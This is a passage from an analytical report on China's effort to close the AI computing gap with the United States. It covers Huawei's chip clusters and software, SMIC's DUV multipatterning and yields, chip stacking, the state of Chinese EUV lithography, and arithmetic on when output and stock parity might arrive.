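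Some chips in a SuperPoD are also better connected than others. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have a fast, direct connection, but data for a distant chip must pass through several shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how much data each chip can send into the network, but this is a poor guide to how fast the data reaches other chips, and Huawei has not published measurements of that speed.

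Some kinds of work suit this arrangement. Many recent language models are divided into numerous "experts", only a few of which handle any given piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips lets each chip hold and run fewer of them, and the messages between chips are very small, so the limited speed of each link matters less. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could narrow the gap in real performance for such work, but it has not seen enough results from production use to conclude that it does. Nvidia is also enlarging its systems and plans a 576-chip version for 2028.

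Connecting chips also does not create more of them. Using its high production assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks. If one SuperPoD equals 17 racks, Huawei's total would match about 10,000 Nvidia racks. Very large clusters could help one Chinese laboratory compete in a single training run, but they affect only the measure of the largest cluster, not output or stock.

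### Better software

Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical power developers can use. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, has had years of attention from the most demanding AI companies. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, and it remains far less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

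Better software could produce large gains. In one SemiAnalysis test, the same Nvidia rack produced almost five times as much text per processor after a change in the software that served the model. Huawei has published much of CANN's code, and it built the 950 to support CUDA's style of programming. The export controls may also help Huawei, because Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix the faults in CANN, and what they learn can inform Huawei's next designs. Because many of these laboratories publish their models openly, they may also share more technical detail with Huawei than American laboratories would with a supplier.

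Epoch AI considers this a realistic way for CANN to become competitive, but one that has barely begun. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. The H100e figures ignore software, so the real gap in 2026 is probably wider than 26 to 1, and better software would first have to bring it down to that ratio. If Huawei then got twice as much useful work as Nvidia from each unit of theoretical computing power, Nvidia's 2026 output would still be worth 13 times Huawei's.

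## Can China reach leading-edge chips without buying EUV machines?

SMIC already makes chips in the 5 to 7 nm class with older DUV machines. These chips have about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC chips in Nvidia's newest processors, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to hold until at least 2030. China could try to close the gap by stacking layers of logic, building its own EUV machine, or finding another way to make small transistors. Huawei plans to sell its first stacked AI chip in 2030. A Chinese EUV machine might print its first working chip at about the same time, but commercial production would probably take several years longer.

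### How multipatterning works

The closest parallel lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure have a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of

pitch = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The best DUV machines use a technique called immersion. They put a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which focuses the light more tightly, as Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, explain. This raises the NA to 1.35, so the limit with 193 nm light is about 71 nm. Standard EUV machines have an NA of only 0.33, but with 13.5 nm light their limit is about 20 nm. In practice, both kinds of machine stay somewhat above these limits.

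SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, has a pitch of 32.5 nm in its densest wiring. SemiAnalysis measured this under a microscope on a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, according to Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*. One DUV exposure cannot print lines that close together. A second exposure can add lines in the gaps between the first set, but that gets the pitch down to about 36 nm at best. Cnews.cz concludes that SMIC probably exposes these layers at least four times.

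Chipmakers can also multiply lines without another exposure. They coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, leaving two thinner ones. This saves lithography time but adds deposition and etching steps, and SMIC was short of the American tools needed for them.

A layer with four exposures occupies a lithography machine for at least four times as long as a layer with one, so the factory needs more machines to process the same number of wafers.

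Each exposure also has to line up with the ones before it. At a pitch of 32.5 nm, the wires and the gaps between them are each about 16 nm wide. An exposure that lands 3 nm to the side narrows a gap by almost a fifth, which makes neighbouring wires more likely to touch.

Small losses also compound with each exposure. Suppose a chip has ten layers at the finest pitch, and each exposure ruins 1 percent of the chips. About 90 percent of the chips survive with one exposure per layer (0.99^10), and about 67 percent survive with four (0.99^40).

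Despite these costs, SMIC has gone further with DUV than many experts expected. The wiring on its N+3 process has a finer pitch than the 36 nm SemiAnalysis found on Intel's 18A, which uses EUV. However, N+3's transistors are much less advanced. SemiAnalysis estimates that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6 nm-class process. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million.

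N+3 is also slower and less energy-efficient than modern processes, according to *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026). When the Kirin 9030 Pro launched in late 2025, SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

### Yield, and the cost of matching by volume

If defects fall at random on a wafer, the chance that a chip has none is

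Y = exp(−D·A)

where Y is the yield, D is the average number of defects per unit of area, and A is the chip's area. Multiplying D by A gives the average number of defects per chip, and the exponential gives the share of chips that have zero. Because area is in the exponent, doubling the size of a chip squares its yield: 50 percent becomes 25 percent.

Epoch AI gives an example based on Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of these chips work, D is 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. An 800-square-millimetre chip, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would then have an average of about 2.1 defects, and only 12 percent would have none. The same formula gives yields for Huawei's AI chips:

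| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.0026 defects per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, each of two dies | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two dies | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 12% |

These results are close to the yields industry sources report. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield on the large Ascend die at 20 percent in early 2025. In December 2026, the Hindustan Times cited industry insiders who put the yield on advanced chips from DUV machines at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. If the 40 percent refers to the Ascend 950, SMIC's defect density has barely changed in almost two years, and yields doubled mainly because Huawei made the dies smaller. That would still be progress, because the newer process is denser and harder to run.

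The formula somewhat underestimates how many large chips are usable. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and designers can often sell a processor with its faulty part switched off.

China could try to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. With half of TSMC's transistor density, SMIC needs twice the silicon area for the same number of transistors. Half the yield doubles that again, so SMIC has to process about four times as many wafers. If each of the finest layers also takes four exposures, SMIC needs 16 DUV exposures where TSMC might need a single EUV exposure.

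Those wafers would match only the number of transistors. SMIC's transistors use more energy for the same work, so a data centre using them would need more electricity and cooling.

SMIC has little spare capacity for this approach. It is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider this shortage a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. High-bandwidth memory also limits output, so more logic wafers would not necessarily mean more AI chips.

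### Has DUV reached its limit?

Chinese factories have stocked up on DUV machines while they can still buy them. China accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. Chinese factories now have 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to one estimate in the Hindustan Times. These machines also make the older types of chips that account for most of China's production, and China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips. SMIC and others could move some machines to AI chips, but they would then make fewer chips for cars and consumer electronics. Even a large stockpile would gradually become less useful if ASML stopped servicing the machines.

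China has also started to make its own immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that absorbed teams from several lithography start-ups (The Standard, *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*). The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to get the first Chinese machines, but a source told Reuters that the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's (The Kathmandu Post, *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, 2026).

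Other reports credit the underlying technology to Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with links to Huawei. All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* compares Yuliangsheng's machine to a model ASML introduced in 2008. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool*, Yuliangsheng designed the machine for 28 nm chips, but SMIC could use it with multipatterning to make 7 nm or even 5 nm chips.

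These machines could help China make more chips of the kind it already makes, but they will not print finer lines than ASML's. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers may have reached their limit: "They are not able to shrink any more". *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that other experts think further steps are possible but unlikely to be worth the cost.

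The evidence supports the weaker view, as Chinese firms are still shrinking their chips without EUV. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by about 20 percent to 137 million transistors per square millimetre, and N+5 is due to follow. CXMT says it uses quadruple patterning to print features with a half-pitch of 11.95 nm in its latest generation of memory chips. The analysis firm TechInsights measured 14.8 nm on the previous generation but has not yet checked the new one, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Memory is easier to shrink this way than logic because its pattern is highly repetitive and it tolerates defects better.

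DUV has therefore not reached a hard physical limit, but each improvement is smaller and more expensive than the last. Meanwhile, TSMC plans to produce chips on its 1.6 nm-class A16 process by 2028 and its 1.4 nm-class A14 process by 2029, so a 20 percent gain at SMIC would not reduce the twofold gap.

### Stacking logic vertically

Huawei's main plan for the 2030s is to stack one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Each transistor remains a 5 to 7 nm-class device, but two layers can fit up to twice as many transistors in the same area.

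The layers need a huge number of connections between them. Memory makers traditionally join the layers of an HBM stack with tiny balls of solder, but these are too large and too far apart for logic. Hybrid bonding presses two very flat surfaces together so that copper pads on one join directly to copper pads on the other. These connections can be dense enough for a single circuit to extend across both layers.

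Stacking can also make a chip faster and save energy, because signals can take a short vertical path instead of crossing a wide die. Huawei hopes eventually to bond memory directly onto logic in the same way. At present, data enters a processor through its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its computing area but only doubles the length of its edges, so larger dies are harder to supply with data. Memory on top of the die could use its whole surface to supply data.

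Huawei released its first partly folded processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a phone in October 2026, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The company reports that folding increased density by 54 percent, cut power use by 41 percent and raised the peak clock speed by 13 percent. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Epoch AI expects that such a chip would still be less energy-efficient than a true 1.4 nm chip, have a lower yield and cost more.

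Huawei's density figures are also hard to compare with TSMC's. Huawei says its 2025 phone chips had 155 million transistors per square millimetre, while SemiAnalysis estimated 113 million for N+3, the process SMIC used for the Kirin 9030. The two companies probably count transistors differently. If the same ratio applies to Huawei's 2031 target of 400 million, that target would be about 290 million by SemiAnalysis's count, not much more than the density of a single layer of TSMC's A16.

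AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds, and heat from an inner layer has to escape through the layer above it. AI chips also have lower yields. If 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks have two good dies. If 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies work, only about 1.5 percent of stacks do, and some of those would then fail in bonding.

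A manufacturer can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones. From 200 large dies, it would get about 24 good ones and could build 12 working stacks, instead of the one or two it would get by bonding at random. But this requires placing dies one at a time. According to Epoch AI, LogicFolding depends mainly on bonding two whole wafers together, so the manufacturer can't discard the bad dies first.

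China is relatively well prepared for this kind of work. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for storage chips. The export controls also don't cover most of the machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But the controls cover some of the tools that etch and fill vertical holes through silicon, which Huawei would need for three or more layers.

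Huawei plans to practise on several generations of phone chips before it folds an AI chip, the Ascend 990, into two layers in 2030. Nvidia will probably do so first, as its Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly stack logic made on TSMC's A16 process. If both layers use A16, Feynman will have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, almost four times as many as the unfolded Ascend chips of the time. A two-layer Ascend on N+4 would have about 274 million in 2030, narrowing the gap back to roughly two to one.

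Folding also does little for China's total output. SMIC has to print both layers, so a two-layer chip uses twice as much wafer area as a single-layer chip of the same size. Folding can improve each chip, and shorter wires may let each transistor do somewhat more work, but it does not increase the number of transistors SMIC can make in a year.

### What a Chinese EUV machine needs

An EUV machine must produce light that does not occur naturally on Earth, direct it with almost perfect mirrors, and position a wafer precisely while printing. China has made progress on some of the parts needed, but the weakest part limits the quality of the whole machine.

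**The light source.** ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. This turns the tin into a plasma of about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which emits 13.5 nm light. Each part of the wafer needs a certain dose of that light, so a machine whose source has a tenth of the power prints roughly a tenth as many wafers an hour. ASML's sources now deliver nearly 600 watts, according to Asia Times.

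In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed output of over 15 watts but did not switch it on. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company probably measured this light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it where it enters the rest of the machine, after much of it has been lost. The published specifications are consistent with this, since a 1,000-watt laser that turns 2 percent of its energy into EUV light produces about 20 watts at the plasma. Even if the 15 watts were comparable to ASML's figure, the source would be 40 times weaker than ASML's.

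Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the light in a vacuum. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, and less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections, which is one reason the light source has to be so powerful. ASML buys its hardest-to-make mirrors from a single company, Zeiss in Germany. If one of them were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Chinese suppliers have not yet matched these mirrors.

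**The stages.** One stage moves the wafer and another moves the mask, which carries the pattern. They must move fast, stay in sync and align each new layer with the last to within a few nanometres. Immersion DUV machines also need very good stages, so China's work on those machines should help.

China needs its own suppliers of EUV masks and resists, and machines to inspect the masks. An EUV mask is a mirror with a pattern on top, and a flaw in it can reappear on every chip. The resist is the coating on the wafer that reacts to the light. Weak light sources are already useful for this work. EUVIC Optics, another Chinese start-up, says its prototype can find defects in chips and test new resists, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). In November 2026 the company raised about $7 million, a small sum for such a difficult technology, to develop the prototype further.

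### The Shenzhen prototype

China also has a complete prototype of an EUV machine. Reuters revealed it in December 2025 in an investigation that Daily Sabah published as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). According to two people with knowledge of the project, a team in Shenzhen finished the machine in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made any working chips at the time of the report.

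The team includes former ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019 and offered them signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved.

The builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. They also used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Reuters' sources said the machine lags behind ASML's mainly because of its optics. A state institute in Changchun got the light into the optical system, but the mirrors and related parts still need a lot of work.

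The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The state-aligned Global Times criticised the Reuters report for relying on unnamed sources but, as Asia Times pointed out, did not deny that the laboratory existed.

Later news has not changed this timetable much. In August 2026, James still described the machine as a prototype that had made no chips. In October, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date. Experts whom Jo (2026) interviewed that month for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could build a commercially viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in South Korea, suggested that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export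 controls are pointless.

Ahn also noted that China had announced a DUV machine years earlier and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Going from announcement to production can take years. However, SMIC is now testing a domestic immersion machine, so some announced projects eventually reach a factory.

### Other light sources and methods

A Chinese team led by Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, uses solid-state lasers to produce EUV light, whereas ASML uses carbon dioxide lasers. China already makes solid-state lasers in quantity for other industries, and using them avoids some foreign patents. In 2025 the team reported converting 3.42 percent of the laser energy into useful EUV light. Commercial machines need about 5.5 percent, and the team thinks 6 percent is possible in theory. A commercial source must also run at high power for months without coating its mirrors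 in tin.

A group at Harbin Institute of Technology vaporises tin with a laser and then heats it with an electric discharge. Its light source reportedly reaches about 100 watts, well above Langdao's, but this kind of source is difficult to make much more powerful. Manufacturers usually use such sources to inspect masks and test resists. The technology might let China print some working chips sooner, but too slowly for commercial production.

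Particle accelerators are another possible source of short-wavelength light. The American start-up Substrate claims to have built a chipmaking machine around one, according to IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025). No company has yet used this approach in mass production.

The start-up Yuanjiwei wants to avoid EUV by making transistors from 2D materials instead of silicon. These materials are only a few atoms thick and leak less current in very small transistors. CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) reports that the company plans to reach the equivalent of 90 nm by the end of 2026, 28 nm in 2027 and 5 nm in 2029. Its current design kit is for 500 nm chips. The silicon industry had far more money and experience and still took decades to make the same progress, so the 2029 date is hard to believe. Yuanjiwei also makes its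 chips on small wafers and plans to combine them with silicon, so its technology is unlikely to replace SMIC's main process soon.

### How long the last steps took ASML

ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first working prototype to commercial chips. Much of the delay came from the light source:

| Years | Progress at ASML | Power of the light source |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | First working prototype | – |
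| 2006–2007 | First machines at research partners | about 10 W |
| 2012–2013 | Early production models | 11 W, then 40 W in tests |
| 2018–2019 | Samsung and TSMC introduce the first commercial EUV processes | 250 W |
| 2025 | Standard equipment at the leading chipmakers | nearly 600 W |

If China developed its 2025 EUV prototype at ASML's pace, it would produce commercial chips with the technology in about 2043. If it took half as long, it would do so in about 2034.

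There are good reasons to expect China to develop EUV faster than ASML did. Unlike ASML at the time, China knows that EUV can work commercially. It also knows which early designs failed. It can hire people who solved the problems the first time, take apart existing machines, and fund the work without needing a profit, whereas ASML almost ran out of money. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the project was "technically feasible" and "just a question of timeline".

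However, some of these advantages help much more with a prototype than with production. Salvaged parts can complete one machine but not dozens. ASML also relies on specialist firms such as Zeiss that spent decades improving their products, so a former ASML engineer may know exactly what a mirror has to do but not how to polish one. Tom's Hardware considers that China hardly has an equivalent supply chain.

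China's DUV programme is a partial test of the follower's advantage. Its first immersion machines are comparable to an 18-year-old ASML model, even though engineers have understood that technology for much longer than EUV. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese machine still depends on Zeiss for its most difficult part, the lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. China would probably be faster now than this record suggests, because its factories had little reason to test an inferior domestic machine while they could buy from ASML. Huawei has since begun funding the suppliers and bringing their machines into factories, a coordinating role that nobody held before.

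Forecasts about Chinese EUV often seem to conflict because they refer to different milestones. The 2028 target and the 2030 estimate are for a first working chip, which could come from one slow machine at enormous cost. A first commercial chip requires a machine that runs reliably for months with acceptable yields. If working chips appear in 2030 and China then needs half of the 12 or 13 years that ASML took to get from research machines to commercial production, its first commercial chips would arrive in about 2036. The government could get there sooner by accepting yields that a private company would reject, since it cares about independence as well as cost.

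Even then, the chips might not be at the leading edge. ASML already sells a more advanced EUV machine, called High-NA, which collects a wider cone of light and prints finer lines. By the mid-2030s, ASML's customers will have had about a decade to learn to use it.

Matching production volume is further away still. China would need enough EUV machines to equip several large factories, and a steady supply of mirrors, masks, resists and spare parts for each. Its DUV programme, which builds a much simpler machine, plans to make 20 in 2027. At that rate, the programme would take six and a half years to build as many as ASML makes in one year.

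## When could the gap close after 2030?

If China starts mass production with its own EUV machines in the 2030s, its yearly output of AI computing power could match the American side's in the 2040s. This could easily happen several years earlier or later, because it depends on how fast both sides grow over more than a decade. Without EUV, China is unlikely to reach parity in output before 2050, unless something like a war over Taiwan stops American growth.

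### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose the leader produces R times as much computing power as the follower. Each year the leader's output grows by a factor of G_L and the follower's by a factor of G_F. After t years, the ratio between them is R × (G_L/G_F)^t. Parity means a ratio of 1, which comes after

t = ln R / ln(G_F / G_L)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If G_F is no larger than G_L, the follower never catches up.

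Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 25 times Huawei's. If Huawei's output quadrupled every year while Nvidia's doubled, Huawei would catch up in about 4.6 years (ln 25 / ln 2). If Huawei's output doubled every year while Nvidia's grew by 50%, it would take about 11 years.

| Yearly growth, follower against leader | R = 10 | R = 25 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× against 2× | 3.3 years | 4.6 years | 5.6 years |
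| 2× against 1.25× | 4.9 years | 6.8 years | 8.3 years |
| 2× against 1.5× | 8.0 years | 11.2 years | 13.6 years |
| 2× against 2× | never | never | never |

How long the gap takes to close depends more on the difference in growth rates than on the size of the gap. In the third row, a gap of 50 takes less than six years longer to close than a gap of 10.

At current growth rates, China would not reach parity. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nvidia's output is expected to grow about 2.1 times a year from 2026 to 2028. Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei in 2030 implies growth of 1.9 to 2.1 times a year, which would at best keep pace with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected Huawei's output to fall as a share of Nvidia's through 2027. Parity would therefore require China's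 growth to speed up or American growth to slow down.

Past growth rates can also be a poor guide. In July 2025, Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown about 24 percent a year since 2017, compared with 13 percent for other chips, and suggested that China could reach parity in bandwidth as soon as the next generation. But Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, a gap that would take about ten years to close at those rates. The gap then widened to 5.5 times, with 22 terabytes per second for Nvidia's Rubin and 4 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

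### How a lag becomes a ratio

The ratio that corresponds to a lag is however much the leader has grown in that time:

R = G^lag

where G is the leader's yearly growth factor. If the frontier doubles every year, a four-year lag is a 16-fold gap (2^4). If the frontier grows 20 percent a year, the same lag is only a twofold gap (1.2^4 ≈ 2.1).

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 102 Nvidia data-centre processors, 16-bit computing performance doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth about every 3.3 years. At those rates, a four-year lag should produce a gap of about 7 times in computing performance and 2.3 times in bandwidth. The actual gaps between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950 series are 6.75 times and 2 times. The match is partly luck, because the 6.75 figure is for 4-bit rather than 16-bit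 performance, but it shows how one lag can produce two very different ratios.

A slower frontier would shrink the ratio even if China never gained a year. Suppose the leader's output doubles every year until 2030 and then grows by only 20 percent a year, while the follower stays exactly four years behind:

| Year | Leader's growth that year | Follower's growth that year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
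| 2030 | 2× | 2× | 16 |
| 2031 | 1.2× | 2× | 9.6 |
| 2032 | 1.2× | 2× | 5.8 |
| 2033 | 1.2× | 2× | 3.5 |
| 2034 | 1.2× | 2× | 2.1 |
| 2035 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 2.1 |

Export controls can keep China four years behind, but they cannot speed up progress at the frontier. If that progress slows, a four-year lead would be a much smaller advantage, even with perfectly enforced controls.

The ratio in this example stops falling at about two, because the follower has reached the part of the leader's history where growth was slow. To reach parity, China would still have to shorten its lag. But a country could make up for a twofold gap by giving its best laboratory a larger share of its chips, which is hardly possible with a 16-fold gap.

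The argument also assumes that the lag stays constant, but the lag in output may be growing, and it can grow even while the output ratio falls. The formula converts a ratio of about 25 in 2026 into a lag of roughly three and a half years at recent growth rates. By 2030 the lag would be more than four years even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, but the ratio would have fallen to between 11 and 17 if Nvidia's output only doubled between 2028 and 2030.

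### Is the frontier about to slow?

The best evidence for a slowdown in output is the supply of EUV machines. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, explained the calculation on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. A one-gigawatt data centre needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and the memory and other chips raise the total to about 2 million. One machine handles about 75 passes an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which comes to roughly 590,000 passes a year. Making the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre therefore occupies about three and a half machines for a year.

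Patel expected chipmakers to have about 700 EUV machines by 2030, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else. ASML was building about 70 machines a year and could reach slightly over 100 by the end of the decade. Adding 100 machines a year to 700 would increase their number by only about 14 percent in the first year. Capacity would grow somewhat faster, because new machines print faster than old ones.

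The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project, uses Patel's estimate to predict that growth in the world's AI capacity will slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times a year by 2031. At the slower rate, a four-year lag would mean a 2.4-fold gap in capacity, compared with about 23-fold at the faster rate.

That forecast measures capacity in gigawatts, though, and newer chips do more computing per watt. The trends in Del Sozzo and colleagues' study imply that performance per watt has grown about 55 percent a year. If that continued, capacity that grew 1.25 times a year in gigawatts would grow about 1.9 times a year in computing power, and a four-year lag would still mean a roughly 14-fold gap. How much growth slows therefore depends on how much more efficient chips can still become.

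Part of the past improvement in Nvidia's chips came from computing with shorter numbers, and that source of improvement is running out. Nvidia claims a thousandfold gain in AI performance between 2016 and 2024, but it compares 16-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the new one. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the gain is about 120-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter. Transistor density is also growing slowly. TSMC's A16 process, due by 2028, should fit a tenth to a quarter more transistors into the same area than the process Nvidia uses for Rubin in 2026.

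Capital may run short before EUV machines do. Patel estimated that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion, so building 200 GW a year would cost $10 trillion, around a third of American GDP. He also estimated that companies were spending nearly $1 trillion on American data centres in 2026. Investors would supply ten times as much only if AI earned extraordinary returns.

A good counterargument is that chip designers can keep improving performance with larger packages, stacked logic and better connections, even if transistors barely shrink. Epoch AI notes that TSMC plans to increase its maximum package size from 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. According to Patel, Nvidia's Blackwell generation runs some large models about 20 times as fast as the previous Hopper generation, at a speed that suits users, although both use the same class of manufacturing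 process. From raw arithmetic performance alone, one would expect a gain of two or three times.

This reply is convincing about the performance of individual chips but less so about total output. Like Huawei's LogicFolding, a larger package uses more silicon per chip, so it does not increase what a fixed number of EUV machines can produce. Better networking and design get more useful work from each wafer, but the controls do not stop Huawei from improving its networking, and China already has strong packaging companies. So Nvidia's best chip will probably keep improving quickly into the early 2030s, while growth in the American side's total output slows.

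### Stock takes longer than output

China could produce as much computing power as the United States in a given year and still have less in total, because the United States would have more chips from earlier years.

Suppose China's output doubles each year, American output grows by half each year, and both reach 100 units in the same year. American output in the preceding years was 67, 44, 30 and so on, which together with that year's 100 adds up to a stock of about 300. China's was 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, for a stock of about 200, counted the same way. If both kept growing at these rates and no chips wore out, China's stock would catch up about a year and a half later.

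The delay between China matching American chip output and matching the American stock of chips is longer when growth is slow, because older chips make up more of the stock. If output grows by a factor of 1.5 a year in China and 1.2 in the United States, the delay is about three years. If China's output only equaled American output from parity onwards, the stocks would not become equal until all the chips made before parity were out of use.

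In the mid-2020s, the difference between stock and output has been small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year.

The largest cluster could reach parity earlier than either, because it depends on one decision about where to put chips. China is still well behind on this measure too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months, and at that rate a 14-fold gap is a lag of about three years.

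### Three scenarios from 2030

The formula starts from the ratio of American to Chinese output in 2030. If Nvidia doubles its output between 2028 and 2030, it will make about 200 million H100e a year. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 44 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2028, which suggests around 450 million for all American designers. Adding the other Chinese designers to Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei gives 15 to 23 million for China. The ratio is therefore about 25. It could be as low as 10 if American output stopped growing after 2028, or as high as 50 if China built less memory capacity than the optimistic case assumes.

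The central case assumes that American output grows by a factor of 1.5 each year after 2030, between the 1.25 and 1.9 from the previous calculations. It assumes that Chinese output grows at the same rate until China has EUV in volume, and then doubles every year, roughly the pace of Huawei's optimistic case for the late 2020s.

| Scenario | EUV production in volume from | Output parity, central case | Range | Stock parity, central case |
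|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early EUV | 2033 | 2044 | 2038–2051 | about 2046 |
| Late EUV | 2040 | 2051 | 2045–2058 | about 2053 |
| No EUV | never | never | 2050 at the earliest | never |

The early end of each EUV range combines a starting ratio of 10 with American output growing by a factor of 1.25 a year. The late end combines a ratio of 50 with growth by a factor of 1.6. The gap could also close outside these ranges. If American output kept growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, China would need more than 60 years to close a 25-fold gap, even if its output doubled every year.

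**Early EUV.** Patel said that ASML needed five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. If the Shenzhen prototype prints working chips in 2028, as the Chinese government wants, volume production could start in 2033. As of June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* gave an 87 percent chance that this will happen before 2033. That seems too high, because China would have to meet its prototype target and then reach volume production at least as fast as ASML did. Earlier targets have slipped. CSIS reported that Huawei was aiming for 5 nm production with EUV by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027, but the prototype had still not made a chip in August 2026.

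In the late EUV scenario, China produces working chips in the early 2030s but takes somewhat longer than ASML did to reach mass production, because it has to develop suppliers of mirrors, masks and light sources at the same time. The estimate for China's first commercial EUV chips, about 2036, is midway between the early and late dates and would put parity in output at about 2047.

Without EUV lithography, China continues to make chips in the 5 to 7 nm class, and its output grows only as fast as it can add wafers and improve its packages. It could still catch up if American growth falls to 1.25 times a year and its own reaches 1.4 times. Closing the gap would then take 20 years if the American lead starts at 10 times, or 28 years if it starts at 25 times.

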